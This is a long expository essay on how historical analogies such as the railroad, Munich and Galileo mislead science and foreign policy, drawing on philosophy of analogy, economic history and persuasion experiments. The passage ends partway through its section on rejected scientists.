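# Historical analogies in science and technology policy: how they mislead and how to check them

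## What a historical analogy claims

A historical analogy is an inference that because a past situation and a present one are alike in some respects, they will be alike in another. People often use such analogies when arguing about science and technology. Researchers whose ideas meet resistance compare themselves with Galileo, politicians describe a rival country's advance as a new Sputnik, and advocates of a large state effort in artificial intelligence call for another Manhattan Project, after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The past episode is usually called the source, and the present case the target.

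*Historical Analogs for the Stimulation of Space Commerce* (NASA, 2015) describes how people in every organisation reason by historical analogy daily, mostly implicitly, from personal anecdote and with faulty logic. One example it gives is comparing future space tourism to cruise-ship holidays. The faults in such reasoning are easier to find once someone has written out the full argument.

### The form of the argument

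*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022), a set of psychological experiments, describes the predictive version in three steps: situation X led to outcome Y, today's situation X′ resembles X, so X′ will lead to an outcome like Y. Its opening example is President Harry Truman, who in July 1950 urged Congress to send troops to South Korea after the North's attack. Truman appealed to "the fateful lesson of the 1930's", when the Allies gave way to one aggression after another, up to the Munich agreement of 1938, and world war followed. In this example, X is the Allies' concessions, Y is the world war, and X′ is Korea in 1950.

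Someone who argues from a historical analogy claims that the episode happened as told, that X caused Y, and that the same cause operates now. The claim that X caused Y is the causal lesson, and it is usually the source of the problem. For example, there are two popular lessons about the Second World War. One is that the Allies brought on the war by appeasing Germany at Munich, and the other is that they did so by treating Germany too harshly in the Versailles Treaty of 1919. A person can believe either one and still have the dates right. Yet, as Ghilani and colleagues noted, commentators used both in the debate over the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, some to call for toughness and some for leniency.

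Even if the Munich lesson is right, Truman's use of it in 1950 was sound only if the governments behind the attack on South Korea would respond to concessions as Hitler had. He needed evidence from 1950 to show that, however well he understood the 1930s.

### Likenesses between cases and causes within them

In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed a way to set out analogical arguments in a table, which Paul Bartha explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). The source goes in one column and the target in another. Thomas Reid, for example, argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants. With Earth on the left and Mars on the right, the rows would show that both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon, and the conclusion would be that Mars, like Earth, may support life. Hesse called the similarities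 across the columns horizontal relations. Vertical relations connect entries within a column, above all as cause and effect. Reid's table would contain many horizontal relations but few reasons why having a moon, for instance, should produce life.

Counting the likenesses between two cases, as textbooks often recommend, is a worthless test of an analogy unless the likenesses are relevant. Peter Achinstein showed this with an absurd example. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" does among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but this gives no reason to think that line segments of equal length do. A difference can also make an analogy stronger. Some scientists have argued that simple life might exist, or have existed, on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes despite the cold. Mars was probably warmer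 3.5 billion years ago, so ancient Mars resembles Antarctica less than present-day Mars does, yet it is the likelier home for life.

Hesse therefore required more than observable likenesses. The source also had to contain causal relations that could hold in the target, and there could be no known difference between the two in anything essential to those relations. Bartha thinks these requirements are nearly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed that lightning, too, would be attracted by pointed metal. His guess was a good one, although he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction, only that they went together.

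Bartha's account sets two requirements for an analogy. First, the source must show a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature that the arguer wants to carry over, which Bartha calls prior association. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which he calls potential for generalisation. This requires above all that there be no critical difference between the cases. An arguer must therefore state the connection before anyone can judge the analogy, and a critic must find a difference that breaks it. Other differences do not count against the analogy, however many there are. An analogy that meets both requirements deserves consideration, but meeting them does not establish how probable its conclusion is.

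### NASA and the railroad

In April 1962 NASA gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences $181,000 to study the wider effects of the space programme. In *Great (Unfulfilled) Expectations* (2008), the historian Jonathan Coopersmith reconstructed what followed. An Academy committee with no historians decided that the railroad was the most fruitful precedent and asked Bruce Mazlish, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assemble eight papers, which appeared in 1965 as *The Railroad and the Space Program*.

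Mazlish's own essay is about analogy, which he thought worked as both myth and model. The historian Patrick McCray explains the distinction in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 1*. As myth, an analogy gives people meaning and emotional security by tying something new to something familiar. As model, it proposes a relation of structure or function that people can use to anticipate effects. According to Coopersmith, Mazlish worried that myths "pass readily into models". For example, an official who thinks of the rocket as the new railroad already has a story in which the railroad opened a continent and enriched a nation, and may start to budget as if the rocket will do the same.

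Mazlish instead wanted detailed empirical study, comparison of whole systems rather than of two isolated elements, and as large a "fair sampling" as possible. He warned that every such invention helps some regions and harms others, that its effects change from one stage of development to the next, and that national style shapes them. He also saw a difficulty that may have no solution, which is that the railroad permanently changed people's sense of time and distance, so any later technology reaches a public that the railroad has already altered.

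In the same volume, Robert Fogel, an economic historian who later won a Nobel prize, considered what NASA could learn from the railroad about economic effects. His answer is close to a worked exercise in Hesse's vertical relations. Fogel argued that the railroad's main economic effect was to lower the cost of transport for activities already under way, and that space flight would not do this. The columns below set out the comparison.

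| Railroad | Space programme in the 1960s | Bearing on a forecast of economic effects |
|---|---|---|
| Large, complex technology that needed new forms of management | The same | Slight: it concerns how to run the enterprise, not what the enterprise returns |
| Changed how people pictured the landscape | Might change how people pictured Earth and space | Slight, though important for culture |
| Cut the cost of moving goods that people already shipped | Moved almost nothing that people already shipped | Decisive: the main cause of the railroad's gains is missing |
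| Competed with rivers and canals | Had no substitute as a way into space | Large: its value lies in what only access to space makes possible |

From the last two rows, Fogel concluded that the most important product of the space programme might be the knowledge gained by exploration. Coopersmith judged this the book's most accurate and most ignored prediction. Fogel had also dismissed the idea that spin-off inventions repaid the cost of railroads, but NASA went on to spend about half of its $35 million first-decade budget for impact studies on tracking and promoting spin-offs.

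The railroad analogy fits some parts of the space programme better than the whole. Communications satellites carry messages that people already sent by cable and radio, so the railroad's causal connection has a counterpart there. By NASA's figures, commercial revenue from space overtook all government spending on it in 1996, at some $77 billion. Even so, the effect did not match the railroad's in size. One forecast of the time was for 1,200 telecommunications satellites to be launched between 1998 and 2007, but the satellite-telephone company Iridium failed in 2000 and investors pulled back.

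Economists also still disagree about the source. Fogel estimated that without railroads the American economy would have lost 2.7 percent of national output. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, found far larger gains from railroads. In an earlier presentation of the work, *Railroads and Manufacturing*, they estimated a loss of 25 percent without them, or 22 percent if the country had built the canals then proposed. They argue that many manufacturers were producing too little, since further output was worth more than it cost to make. Cheaper transport let these manufacturers expand, and the country gained the difference between the value of the extra output and its cost, on top of the saving on freight.

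Sixty years after the NASA study, the estimated economic effect of the railroads had grown about ninefold. This undermines any argument against the space programme that relied on railroads having achieved little. But the larger estimate does not make the analogy sound, because these gains also came from cheaper transport between existing producers and their markets. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's broader lesson is about infrastructure that very many firms use, which may include a navigation satellite but does not include a Moon rocket.

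How people describe the target also does much to determine which precedent they choose. Describing a rocket as a means of transport brings the railroad to mind, while describing space as a hostile place where people must learn to live brings to mind the Arctic and the oceans, which Coopersmith suggests might have been better analogies for NASA. McCray found the same in the debate over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. People who pictured it as something that could spread across the land used a different precedent from those who pictured a hazardous material in a factory, and the two precedents suggested different kinds of regulation.

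### What people use analogies for

How much evidence an analogy needs depends on what it is used for. An analogy needs very little to suggest a hypothesis. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only in "some very slight degree", and that the real test was whether the idea explained a large number of facts. The risk at this stage is relying on the analogy for too long. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tiny tuning forks and for many years searched the light that elements give off for the patterns of musical harmonics. Quantum theory eventually explained that light in an entirely different way.

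One well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible, provided that nothing known rules it out in the target. Fogel and another contributor to the NASA volume, Paul Cootner, stressed that the railroad's full effects took decades to emerge. Their example is a fair reply to anyone who calls a technology a failure because it has achieved little after ten years, but it doesn't indicate how many slow starters eventually succeed.

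To predict from an analogy, a forecaster has to show that the cause operates in both cases and have some idea of how often the outcome follows. A single episode isn't enough to estimate that frequency. Mazlish's fair sample would have to include the canals, airships and other ventures that disappointed their backers. Someone who picks the railroad because it succeeded leaves those failures out.

Using an analogy to recommend a policy requires still more evidence. The arguer must show that the recommended action is what helped in the past, that someone can take it now, and that it beats the alternatives. Fogel applied the last condition to NASA when he asked whether its programme would add more to national income than the same resources invested elsewhere. Newer railroad research could be used to argue for public funding of space flight. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the railroads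 captured only 8 percent of the annual return that their capital yielded to society, which might suggest that private investors will neglect such projects and that the state should pay for space flight. That inference holds only if space flight also spreads large benefits among people who do not pay for it, and if no cheaper public project would do as much. Proposals for new institutions rely on similar unstated premises. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of the comparisons people make in AI policy, notes that those who model a world AI body on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the physics laboratory CERN often tacitly compare AI to the subject matter of those organisations.

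An analogy can persuade as long as its audience accepts it, and psychologists have measured how far audiences do. Its persuasiveness is not evidence for any of the three claims. A speaker who says "another Sputnik" to win a budget is also predicting and prescribing, and should provide evidence for both.

### Whig history

So far this section has barely questioned the claim that the episode happened as told. The English historian Herbert Butterfield gave the standard reason for doubting it in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). He described a tendency among historians to side with Protestants and Whigs (the English party that saw itself as the defender of liberty against the crown), to praise revolutions that succeeded, and to tell the past so that it ratifies the present. "Whig history" has since become the general name for telling the past as progress towards present views. Jardine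 (2003) points out that historians already had a plainer word for such faults, "anachronistic", which they also applied to errors such as the clock in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*.

Butterfield argued that the distortion arises because a historian who keeps the present in view can quickly sort historical figures into those who furthered progress and those who hindered it. He can then draw a line from Martin Luther through a succession of Whigs to modern liberty, and forget that the line is "merely a mental trick", not a chain of causes. Luther's movement happened to suit the ambitions of princes, and nobody knows what would have become of it otherwise. Butterfield thought the modern world came out of the clash between Protestants and Catholics, and that both sides would have hated some of the results. Abridgement makes the distortion worse, because a short account has to leave things out,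 and keeping whatever led to the present is a convenient way to choose.

Butterfield's examples in these passages are religious and political, but the sorting is even easier in science, where a modern textbook seems to show who was right. In 1769 Joseph Priestley suggested that electrical attraction weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does. The evidence was that a hollow charged sphere has no electrical influence inside it, just as a hollow shell of matter exerts no gravitational pull inside it. At the time, this was one of many conjectures that fitted what people knew, and the analogy only picked it out as worth testing. Reading the episode backwards makes it look like a discovery that others were slow to accept, and leaves out the other conjectures and whatever good reasons people had for holding them.

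Anyone who wants to argue from the episode needs to know why Priestley's contemporaries doubted him. Without those reasons, the story is about one person who was right and a crowd who would not listen, and almost anybody whose work is rejected can claim the resemblance. A historian of science knows that the inverse-square law is correct and need not pretend otherwise. That knowledge settles whether Priestley was right, but whether a contemporary was unreasonable to doubt him depends on what that contemporary could have known.

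Butterfield thought the past could be compared with the present. He held that even the most dissimilar people are "never absolutely unlike", since otherwise nobody could understand a sixteenth-century mind. But he thought the historian's main job was to show how past and present differ. His example was Magna Carta, a feudal document in a feudal setting, with implications that later admirers had not suspected.

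## How historical analogies sway opinion and decisions

Before the Gulf War of 1991, Americans who wanted to fight Iraq compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, while opponents warned of another Vietnam. People's support for military intervention correlates with whether they prefer the World War II or the Vietnam analogy, but the analogy may have persuaded them, or they may have chosen it to fit a view they already held. Psychologists and political scientists have therefore run experiments that randomly assign people to different analogies.

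### Irrelevant likenesses

Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, tested whether a resemblance can influence people even when it has no bearing on the decision. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. Then 42 political science students advised on an invented international crisis, and their advice changed depending on whether irrelevant details in the description recalled the Second World War or Vietnam. In Hesse's terms, the details were horizontal relations (similarities between cases) without a corresponding vertical relation (a causal connection within each case).

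Ghilani and colleagues note that the effect occurred even though the students saw no explicit similarity between the crisis and either war. With only 42 students, however, the experiment gives little idea of how large the effect is.

A laboratory experiment in *War Cues and Foreign Policy Acts* (1987) suggests that a reminder of war can affect people's choices whatever its lesson. Some participants read about the slaughter of the First World War, some about Allied weakness before the Second, and some read nothing. They then chose actions, from cooperative to hostile, in five rounds of a dispute between two fictional countries. Among participants with dominant personalities, both texts led to more hostile choices, although the one about slaughter might be expected to encourage caution and the one about weakness firmness. So a person who becomes more hawkish after hearing about Munich may be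 reacting to the reminder of war rather than to the lesson of Munich.

### Who is who in an analogy

People also use an analogy to match present figures and countries with past ones. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and to name the Second World War counterparts of President Bush and the main countries. They asked on 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began. About a third of the students named no counterpart for Bush.

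The researchers focused on 42 students whose answers showed basic knowledge of the earlier war. Of these, 34 matched the president and his country consistently, pairing either Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with its earlier self, or Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. Their matches for other countries depended on which pairing they used. Of the students who gave Saudi Arabia a counterpart, half chose Britain when they had matched the United States with its earlier self, but none did when they had matched the United States with Britain, and most of that second group chose France.

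In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but emphasising different leaders and countries. Students who read a history that stressed Churchill and Britain usually matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. Those who read one that stressed Roosevelt and the United States usually matched Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with itself in the earlier war. When a history stressed Churchill but gave the main national role to the United States, students mostly still matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. Of the 50 students who gave clear answers, 88 percent matched Bush and the United States with a leader and that leader's own country.

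A speaker can therefore change how people understand an analogy, without saying anything false, by choosing which facts about the source to tell. The role an audience takes on may matter, since Churchill's Britain fought Hitler from the start and Roosevelt's United States joined only after Japan attacked it. But Spellman and Holyoak measured only who stood for whom, not whether the matching made anyone more willing to fight. They wrote that it would be little exaggeration to say the United States "went to war over an analogy", but they based this on published reports of leaders' decisions.

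### Lessons and forecasts

Ghilani and colleagues tested whether a lesson about the past changes what people expect to happen next. In the first two experiments, participants read a short text giving either the Versailles lesson about harshness or the Munich lesson about appeasement. Then, in what looked like a separate study, they read an invented news article that described American policy in the Iran nuclear negotiations as either uncompromising or conciliatory. Finally, they divided 100 percent among three things Iran might do within five years: use nuclear energy for civilian purposes, use it for military purposes, or give it up. If the lesson influenced these expectations, readers of the Munich text would expect worse results from a conciliatory policy, and readers of the Versailles text would expect worse results from an uncompromising one.

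Among 132 mostly Belgian students in March 2015, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Looking further into the data, the researchers found the expected pattern among students who reported knowing less about Iran and the news. They then registered their predictions and repeated the experiment in August 2016 with 392 British adults. They again found no overall effect, and the lesson's influence again depended on how much people knew. But the shift among less informed people was not statistically significant on its own, and better informed people tended to move against the lesson.

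The third experiment concerned Italy's part in the campaign against Islamic State. The 361 participants, mostly Belgian and French, read about American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998. Some then read an invented passage saying that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, while others read that they had prevented something worse. According to the paper, people who read that the strikes had backfired expected less success from the Italian intervention. However, in the paper's table of unadjusted averages, this group expected more success than the other. The groups' initial expectations were too similar for the statistical adjustment to explain the reversal, so either the text or the table probably contains an error.

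In the fourth experiment, 397 people read that Kosovo's 1991 referendum had played either a major or a minor part in causing the later war there, and then judged the prospects of Catalonia after its own referendum. The researchers found no difference between the two groups' judgments. They suggest that even a minor role may have made readers as pessimistic as a major one.

Pooling all 1,282 participants gave an effect of d = −0.08, where d is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. The minus sign means that expectations moved in the direction of the lesson. The effect is not significantly different from zero, and would amount to about three points on the Iran scale, which ran from −100 to 100. Among people one standard deviation below average in knowledge of the present case, the effect was −0.24, or about ten points.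 This estimate is clearly different from zero if the true effect was the same in all four experiments, but its significance is only borderline if the true effect could vary between them.

Other results also suggest that the influence is weak. Lessons consistently affected answers only when people had to divide 100 percent among the possible outcomes. The lesson made no difference when the British participants used ordinary rating scales to judge whether a bad outcome was inevitable or foreseeable. In the third experiment, people who thought the comparison with 1998 was sound were no more affected than people who did not. If this is generally true, convincing an audience that two cases differ may not undo the influence of comparing them.

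### Persuading the public

Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, found a clearer effect in three experiments with 4,444 Americans. Respondents read about a crisis set in 2030 and the president's response. In one scenario China invades Taiwan, and in another it builds a military base in Panama. Some respondents also read a historical justification, in which the president cited Munich to support a strong military response over Taiwan, or the Cuban missile crisis to support a naval blockade of the Panamanian base. On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. The effect was broadly similar among Democrats and Republicans, and among hawks and doves.

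This figure compares an analogy with no justification, so it could reflect the value of giving any reason. The third experiment, with 1,469 people, tested this possibility in the Taiwan scenario. Some respondents read that the president was relying on Munich, others on gut instinct, and others on the advice of experts in the Defense and State Departments. The instinct and expert versions both said that China wants to expand and that giving way would encourage it, which is also what the Munich analogy implies. Munich was more persuasive than instinct, but not distinguishably more or less persuasive than expert advice. People seem to have wanted some backing for the claim, and to have accepted history about as readily as expertise.

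Analogies also raised favourable views of the president's competence, intelligence and knowledge of history by 14.2 points, compared with 7.8 points for belief that the policy would succeed. An audience may take an analogy partly as a sign that the speaker has thought carefully. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), reports that justifications other than historical analogies worked in similar ways.

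Some analogies had no significant effect. In a scenario about Iran's nuclear programme, the president cited Vietnam or the Philippine–American War as a reason not to overthrow the Iranian government, and ordered a limited strike on nuclear sites instead. The analogies gave little direct support to the strike itself.

*The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (Menon, Abramson and colleagues, 2025) studied speeches from a real war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky adapted his appeals to each country's past. He told Israel's parliament that Ukrainians were looking for security "as you once searched", reminded the US Congress of Pearl Harbor and 11 September, and quoted Churchill to the British Parliament (*Your past is my present*, The Conversation). The researchers showed excerpts from his speeches to people in Britain, the United States,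 Germany and Israel. The excerpts stirred the expected emotions in all four countries but increased support for aid to Ukraine only in Israel.

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results.

| | Blair and colleagues | Menon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Invented, set in 2030 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
| Speaker | The respondents' own president | A foreign president asking for help |
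| Use of the past | Mostly to argue for a particular response | To connect Ukraine's situation with the audience's own history |
| Question put to respondents | Did the president choose the best strategy? | Should our country aid Ukraine? |

The most likely explanation is that opinions were easier to change in the invented crises. Nobody had a settled view of a Chinese base in Panama in 2030, whereas many people had opinions about Ukraine and had already met comparisons with the Second World War. Political Violence at a Glance's *How Historical Analogies Woke Up the West* describes how the first images of the invasion, such as Russian columns crossing the border, made those comparisons resonate in Western capitals. One more excerpt would add little for people who had already absorbed the analogy. The Israeli result fits this explanation because people there thought their country was doing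 too little, so they had an obvious change to support. The choice of historical event cannot explain that result by itself, since Zelensky also invoked the Holocaust in Germany, though it has a very different meaning there.

The question respondents were asked probably mattered too. They give up nothing by agreeing that a president chose well, but aid costs the country money. An analogy that makes its speaker look competent should also help most when people are judging that speaker's decision. Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, they cannot show how much each difference contributed.

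People's opinions about their own conflict are also hard to change. In *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes*, Shulman, Reifen-Tagar and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with Jewish Israelis. In the first, 178 people watched a three-minute film about either the Northern Ireland conflict and its peace agreement or tourism in Belfast. Across the four experiments, learning about the peace process generally made people more inclined to believe that conflicts can change and more willing to reconsider their views about their own conflict. However, it did not increase hope, and it raised support for conciliatory policies in only two of the experiments.

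The film often changed beliefs when it left out the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but drawing the comparison explicitly at the start was largely ineffective. Shulman and colleagues suggest that an explicit comparison may make people defensive, draw their attention to the differences, or deprive them of the chance to reach the conclusion themselves. In the fourth experiment, left-wing participants who saw the film rated their own conflict as less unique by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, while right-wing participants hardly changed.

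### How officials choose analogies

Officials can also rely on poor analogies, even though they usually know far more about a crisis than the people in these experiments. The historian Ernest May, writing in 1973, found that policymakers tend to use the first comparison that comes to mind and do not test whether it is relevant, according to a summary by Blair and colleagues. May later developed a method with Richard Neustadt for checking analogies before relying on them.

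The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1976 why that first comparison is often a bad guide. People remember how a dramatic event ended but pay little attention to its causes, so they draw lessons that are superficial and too general. They also fail to search several past cases for the one that best helps them understand the present. Officials are especially likely to choose events they lived and governed through. An official may vividly remember the failed concessions at Munich, but concessions that quietly settled a dispute are much less memorable. Relying on memory can therefore amount to selecting cases by their outcome, even if the official doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

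Laboratory research supports part of this account. In the experiments that Spellman and Holyoak reviewed, surface resemblance strongly influenced which past case people recalled. Once they had a case in mind, they were better at comparing its causes with those of the present one. An official may therefore reason competently about Munich and still go wrong because a different case would have been more useful.

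National memory also affects which analogies leaders choose. Peace Research Center Prague's *Historical analogies, traumatic past and responses to the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes a comparison of speeches by German, Polish and Czech leaders responding to the Russian invasion. The leaders drew on their own countries' experiences, including the Second World War, the Cold War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Resemblance to the war in Ukraine cannot explain why their analogies differed, because they were all responding to the same war. They may have thought first of their own country's past or chosen what their voters would recognise.

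### Do analogies shape decisions or only justify them?

A public speech is weak evidence that an analogy influenced the speaker, because politicians also use historical lessons to sell policies they favour for other reasons. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* says that such politicians "reason in reverse". Some even rewrite the history to fit the policy. For instance, American supporters of military intervention retold Vietnam as a war the United States could have won, which gave them a lesson about persevering.

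In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong tested whether analogies do more than this. Khong studied two American decisions of 1965, to bomb North Vietnam in February and to send ground troops in July. The officials involved drew mainly on Munich, the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 and, most of all, the Korean War.

Khong compared these analogies with the options officials were considering. A general wish to contain communism explains why they acted, but it was compatible with several options, including heavier bombing than they chose. The Korean analogy explains the choice more precisely. In Korea, American force had saved a non-communist south from a communist north, but advancing too far had brought China into the war. Someone who drew both lessons would intervene in Vietnam but limit the intervention, as the United States did. Officials also used the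 analogies in private discussions, where they had no public to persuade.

This is good evidence that the Korean analogy helped to narrow the options, but it does not rule out the alternative. Officials have to persuade one another in private too, so someone who already wanted a limited war could have chosen Korea because it suited that policy. Officials could also have feared Chinese intervention because of what they knew about China in 1965. Khong also found that officials held on to their analogies as evidence against the policy mounted. That is hard to explain if they used the analogies only to persuade others, although people committed to a policy often defend it for other reasons.

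If expert advice persuades the public about as well as history does, as the survey experiments suggest, leaders have no obvious reason to prefer history in their speeches. Blair and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why they use it anyway. Analogies may be especially useful to leaders in making up their own minds, as Khong's work suggests, or leaders may overestimate how persuasive analogies are.

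### Beyond foreign policy

Most of this evidence concerns war and diplomacy, and none of the experiments described so far tested an analogy about a technology. Blair and colleagues cite research in Chile by Thaler, Mueller and Mosinger (2023), who compared police brutality with repression under the Pinochet dictatorship. The comparison increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it, such as those on the left. Closer to science policy, Shulman and colleagues cite an experiment by Raimi and colleagues (2017) in which an analogy with medical diseases strengthened the belief that climate change requires mitigation, though that analogy drew on a kind of illness rather than a historical episode.

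The foreign-policy results suggest that analogies could have a larger or smaller effect on opinion about artificial intelligence. The effect could be larger because many people know little about the technology, and in the experiments by Ghilani and colleagues, less knowledgeable people were more easily influenced. But those experiments gave each person one lesson at a time, whereas someone following the debate over AI may hear about the Manhattan Project, the atomic energy agency and the Luddites in the same week, which could weaken the effect of each. The 7.4-point gain for an American president in an invented crisis is therefore a poor guide to how much any one of these comparisons changes opinion about AI.

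## When the experts were wrong: Galileo, Semmelweis, Wegener and Rutherford

People who defend an idea that most specialists reject often reply that specialists rejected Galileo too. In a presidential debate in September 2011, Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, defended doubts about climate science by saying that "Galileo got outvoted for a spell". Others cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to disinfect their hands before delivering babies, Alfred Wegener, who proposed that continents move, or Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who blamed stomach ulcers on a bacterium. In each case, the arguer points out that experts rejected both the old idea and the new one, and infers that the new one is also right. This inference works only if being rejected makes an idea more likely to be right, and the historical record offers less evidence of that than the popular stories suggest.

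### Galileo and the size of the stars

Galileo had no proof that the Earth moves around the Sun, although in the popular story his telescope provided it and his opponents refused to look through it. *The Vatican and the Fallibility of Science* (2024) describes the case astronomers made against him as calm, objective and scientifically robust. The Church did persecute him, ordering him in 1616 to stop defending the Sun-centred system of Copernicus, trying him in 1633 and keeping him under house arrest until he died.

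By Galileo's time, the experts who rejected Copernicus's system preferred that of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. It had replaced Ptolemy's ancient system, in which everything circles the Earth, as their preferred alternative. Brahe's system and Copernicus's predict exactly the same view of the Sun, Moon and planets from Earth (Graney 2011, *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth*). Galileo discovered that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which showed that Venus circles the Sun. This ruled out Ptolemy's system but was consistent with Brahe's. Galileo also argued, mistakenly, that the Earth's motion causes the tides.

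Only observations of the stars could distinguish Copernicus's system from Brahe's. If the Earth circles the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody could detect this shift, called annual parallax. Copernicus answered that the stars were too far away for it to be visible. Brahe saw that they would then have to be enormous, because they seemed to the naked eye to have a measurable width. The angle by which a star appears to shift as the Earth crosses its orbit is the same as the angle the orbit would fill seen from the star. If the shift is smaller than the star's apparent width, the star must be wider than the Earth's orbit. Given the distances both sides accepted, some stars would have had to be about nine million times as large as the Sun. In Brahe's system, they could lie just beyond Saturn and be of ordinary size.

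The telescope did not remove the problem, because seventeenth-century telescopes showed stars as clear disks, which astronomers understandably took for the bodies of the stars. In 1651 the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli published the measured widths of 21 of these disks, with instructions for repeating the work. If the Earth moved, stars that wide would still have to be gigantic. Riccioli's book went through 126 arguments about the Earth's motion, 49 for and 77 against. He dismissed most of them, including many on his own side, and gave religious arguments only a minor part. The few he thought unanswerable were all against motion. They included the size of the stars and the lack of any sign that the Earth's rotation deflected falling bodies or cannonballs, which physicists now call the Coriolis effect.

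Riccioli's verdict is weak evidence by itself, since a Jesuit could hardly have concluded in print that the Earth moves. But anyone could check his reasoning, and Copernicans had no good reply. Some said that giant stars displayed the majesty of God. According to *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019), two of their opponents, Locher and Scheiner, found this "laughable". Others, including Kepler, simply accepted that the stars were huge. The physics of the time did not rule out such stars, so the objection depended on a judgement that they were absurd. Galileo had his own evidence against the Earth's motion. He had observed pairs of stars that appear close together, expecting one to shift against the other if they lay at different distances, and had seen no shift. He never published these observations, and *Galileo's Double Star* suggests that publishing them would have delayed acceptance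 of his theory.

The scientific objections may also have reached the Church. *Galileo between Jesuits* (2021) argues that Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, who took part in the 1616 decision, would have learned about the giant stars from Jesuit astronomers. This is an inference, and even good advice on astronomy would not have justified silencing anyone.

In 1674 the English scientist Robert Hooke still thought that only parallax could settle whether the Earth moved, according to *Visible Stars as Apparent Observational Evidence in Favor of the Copernican Principle* (2009). Isaac Newton's physics of 1687 then explained how the Earth could orbit the Sun, and it persuaded many people. Direct evidence came in 1728, when James Bradley found that the Earth's motion slightly changes the direction from which starlight seems to come. Friedrich Bessel finally measured the parallax of a star in 1838, according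 to *Seeing Earth's Orbit in the Stars* (Timberlake, 2012). Astronomers dropped the argument about giant stars when they realised that their instruments produced the disks, which *Of Mites and Men* (2018) traces to diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through an opening.

### Semmelweis, Wegener and the ulcer bacterium

The story of Semmelweis is told as one of professional pride, in which doctors let mothers die rather than admit to killing them. He worked at the Vienna General Hospital, where one maternity clinic trained doctors and another trained midwives. In 1846 about 11 percent of mothers died in the doctors' clinic and fewer than 3 percent in the midwives'. The doctors and their students also dissected corpses. After a colleague was wounded during an autopsy and died with symptoms like the mothers', Semmelweis concluded that the students were carrying "cadaverous particles"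 on their hands. From May 1847 he made them wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and in 1848 the death rate in their clinic was about 1.3 percent, much the same as in the midwives' clinic.

Critics probably resisted partly out of pride, but they also had arguments. Carl Levy, who ran a maternity hospital in Copenhagen, doubted that the tiny amount of matter under a fingernail could kill. He pointed out that death rates in such hospitals rose and fell anyway, and thought that a ban on dissection during the trial would have been a clearer test. Semmelweis made things harder for himself by not publishing a full account until 1861, and by insisting that decaying animal matter caused every case of the fever, when patients could catch it from one another. He died in 1865, and doctors were generally persuaded only after Joseph Lister had introduced antiseptic surgery in 1867 and Louis Pasteur had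 found streptococcal bacteria in infected mothers in 1879.

His critics have less excuse than Galileo's. Washing hands is cheap, and any hospital could have tried it without agreeing about particles.

Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued from 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass. The coastlines on either side of the Atlantic fit together, and many of their rocks and fossils match. Many geologists were scornful, but they had also found serious faults in his case, which the popular story of a mocked outsider who was proved right leaves out. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener relied on, from the Earth's rotation and the tides, were far too weak to move a continent. Wegener also cited measurements that had Greenland drifting west by many metres a year, hundreds of times the true rate.

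The geologists' own explanation of the fossils was no better. They supposed that land bridges had once joined the continents and had since sunk, although light continental rock should not sink into the denser rock below. A few specialists, such as Alexander du Toit in South Africa, supported Wegener throughout. The rest changed their minds in the 1960s, half a century after his proposal, when surveys of the ocean floor found matching magnetic stripes on both sides of the mid-ocean ridges, a sign that new floor was forming there and spreading outwards. The theory they accepted, plate tectonics, differed from Wegener's because the ocean floor moves as well, whereas he had pictured the continents pushing through it.

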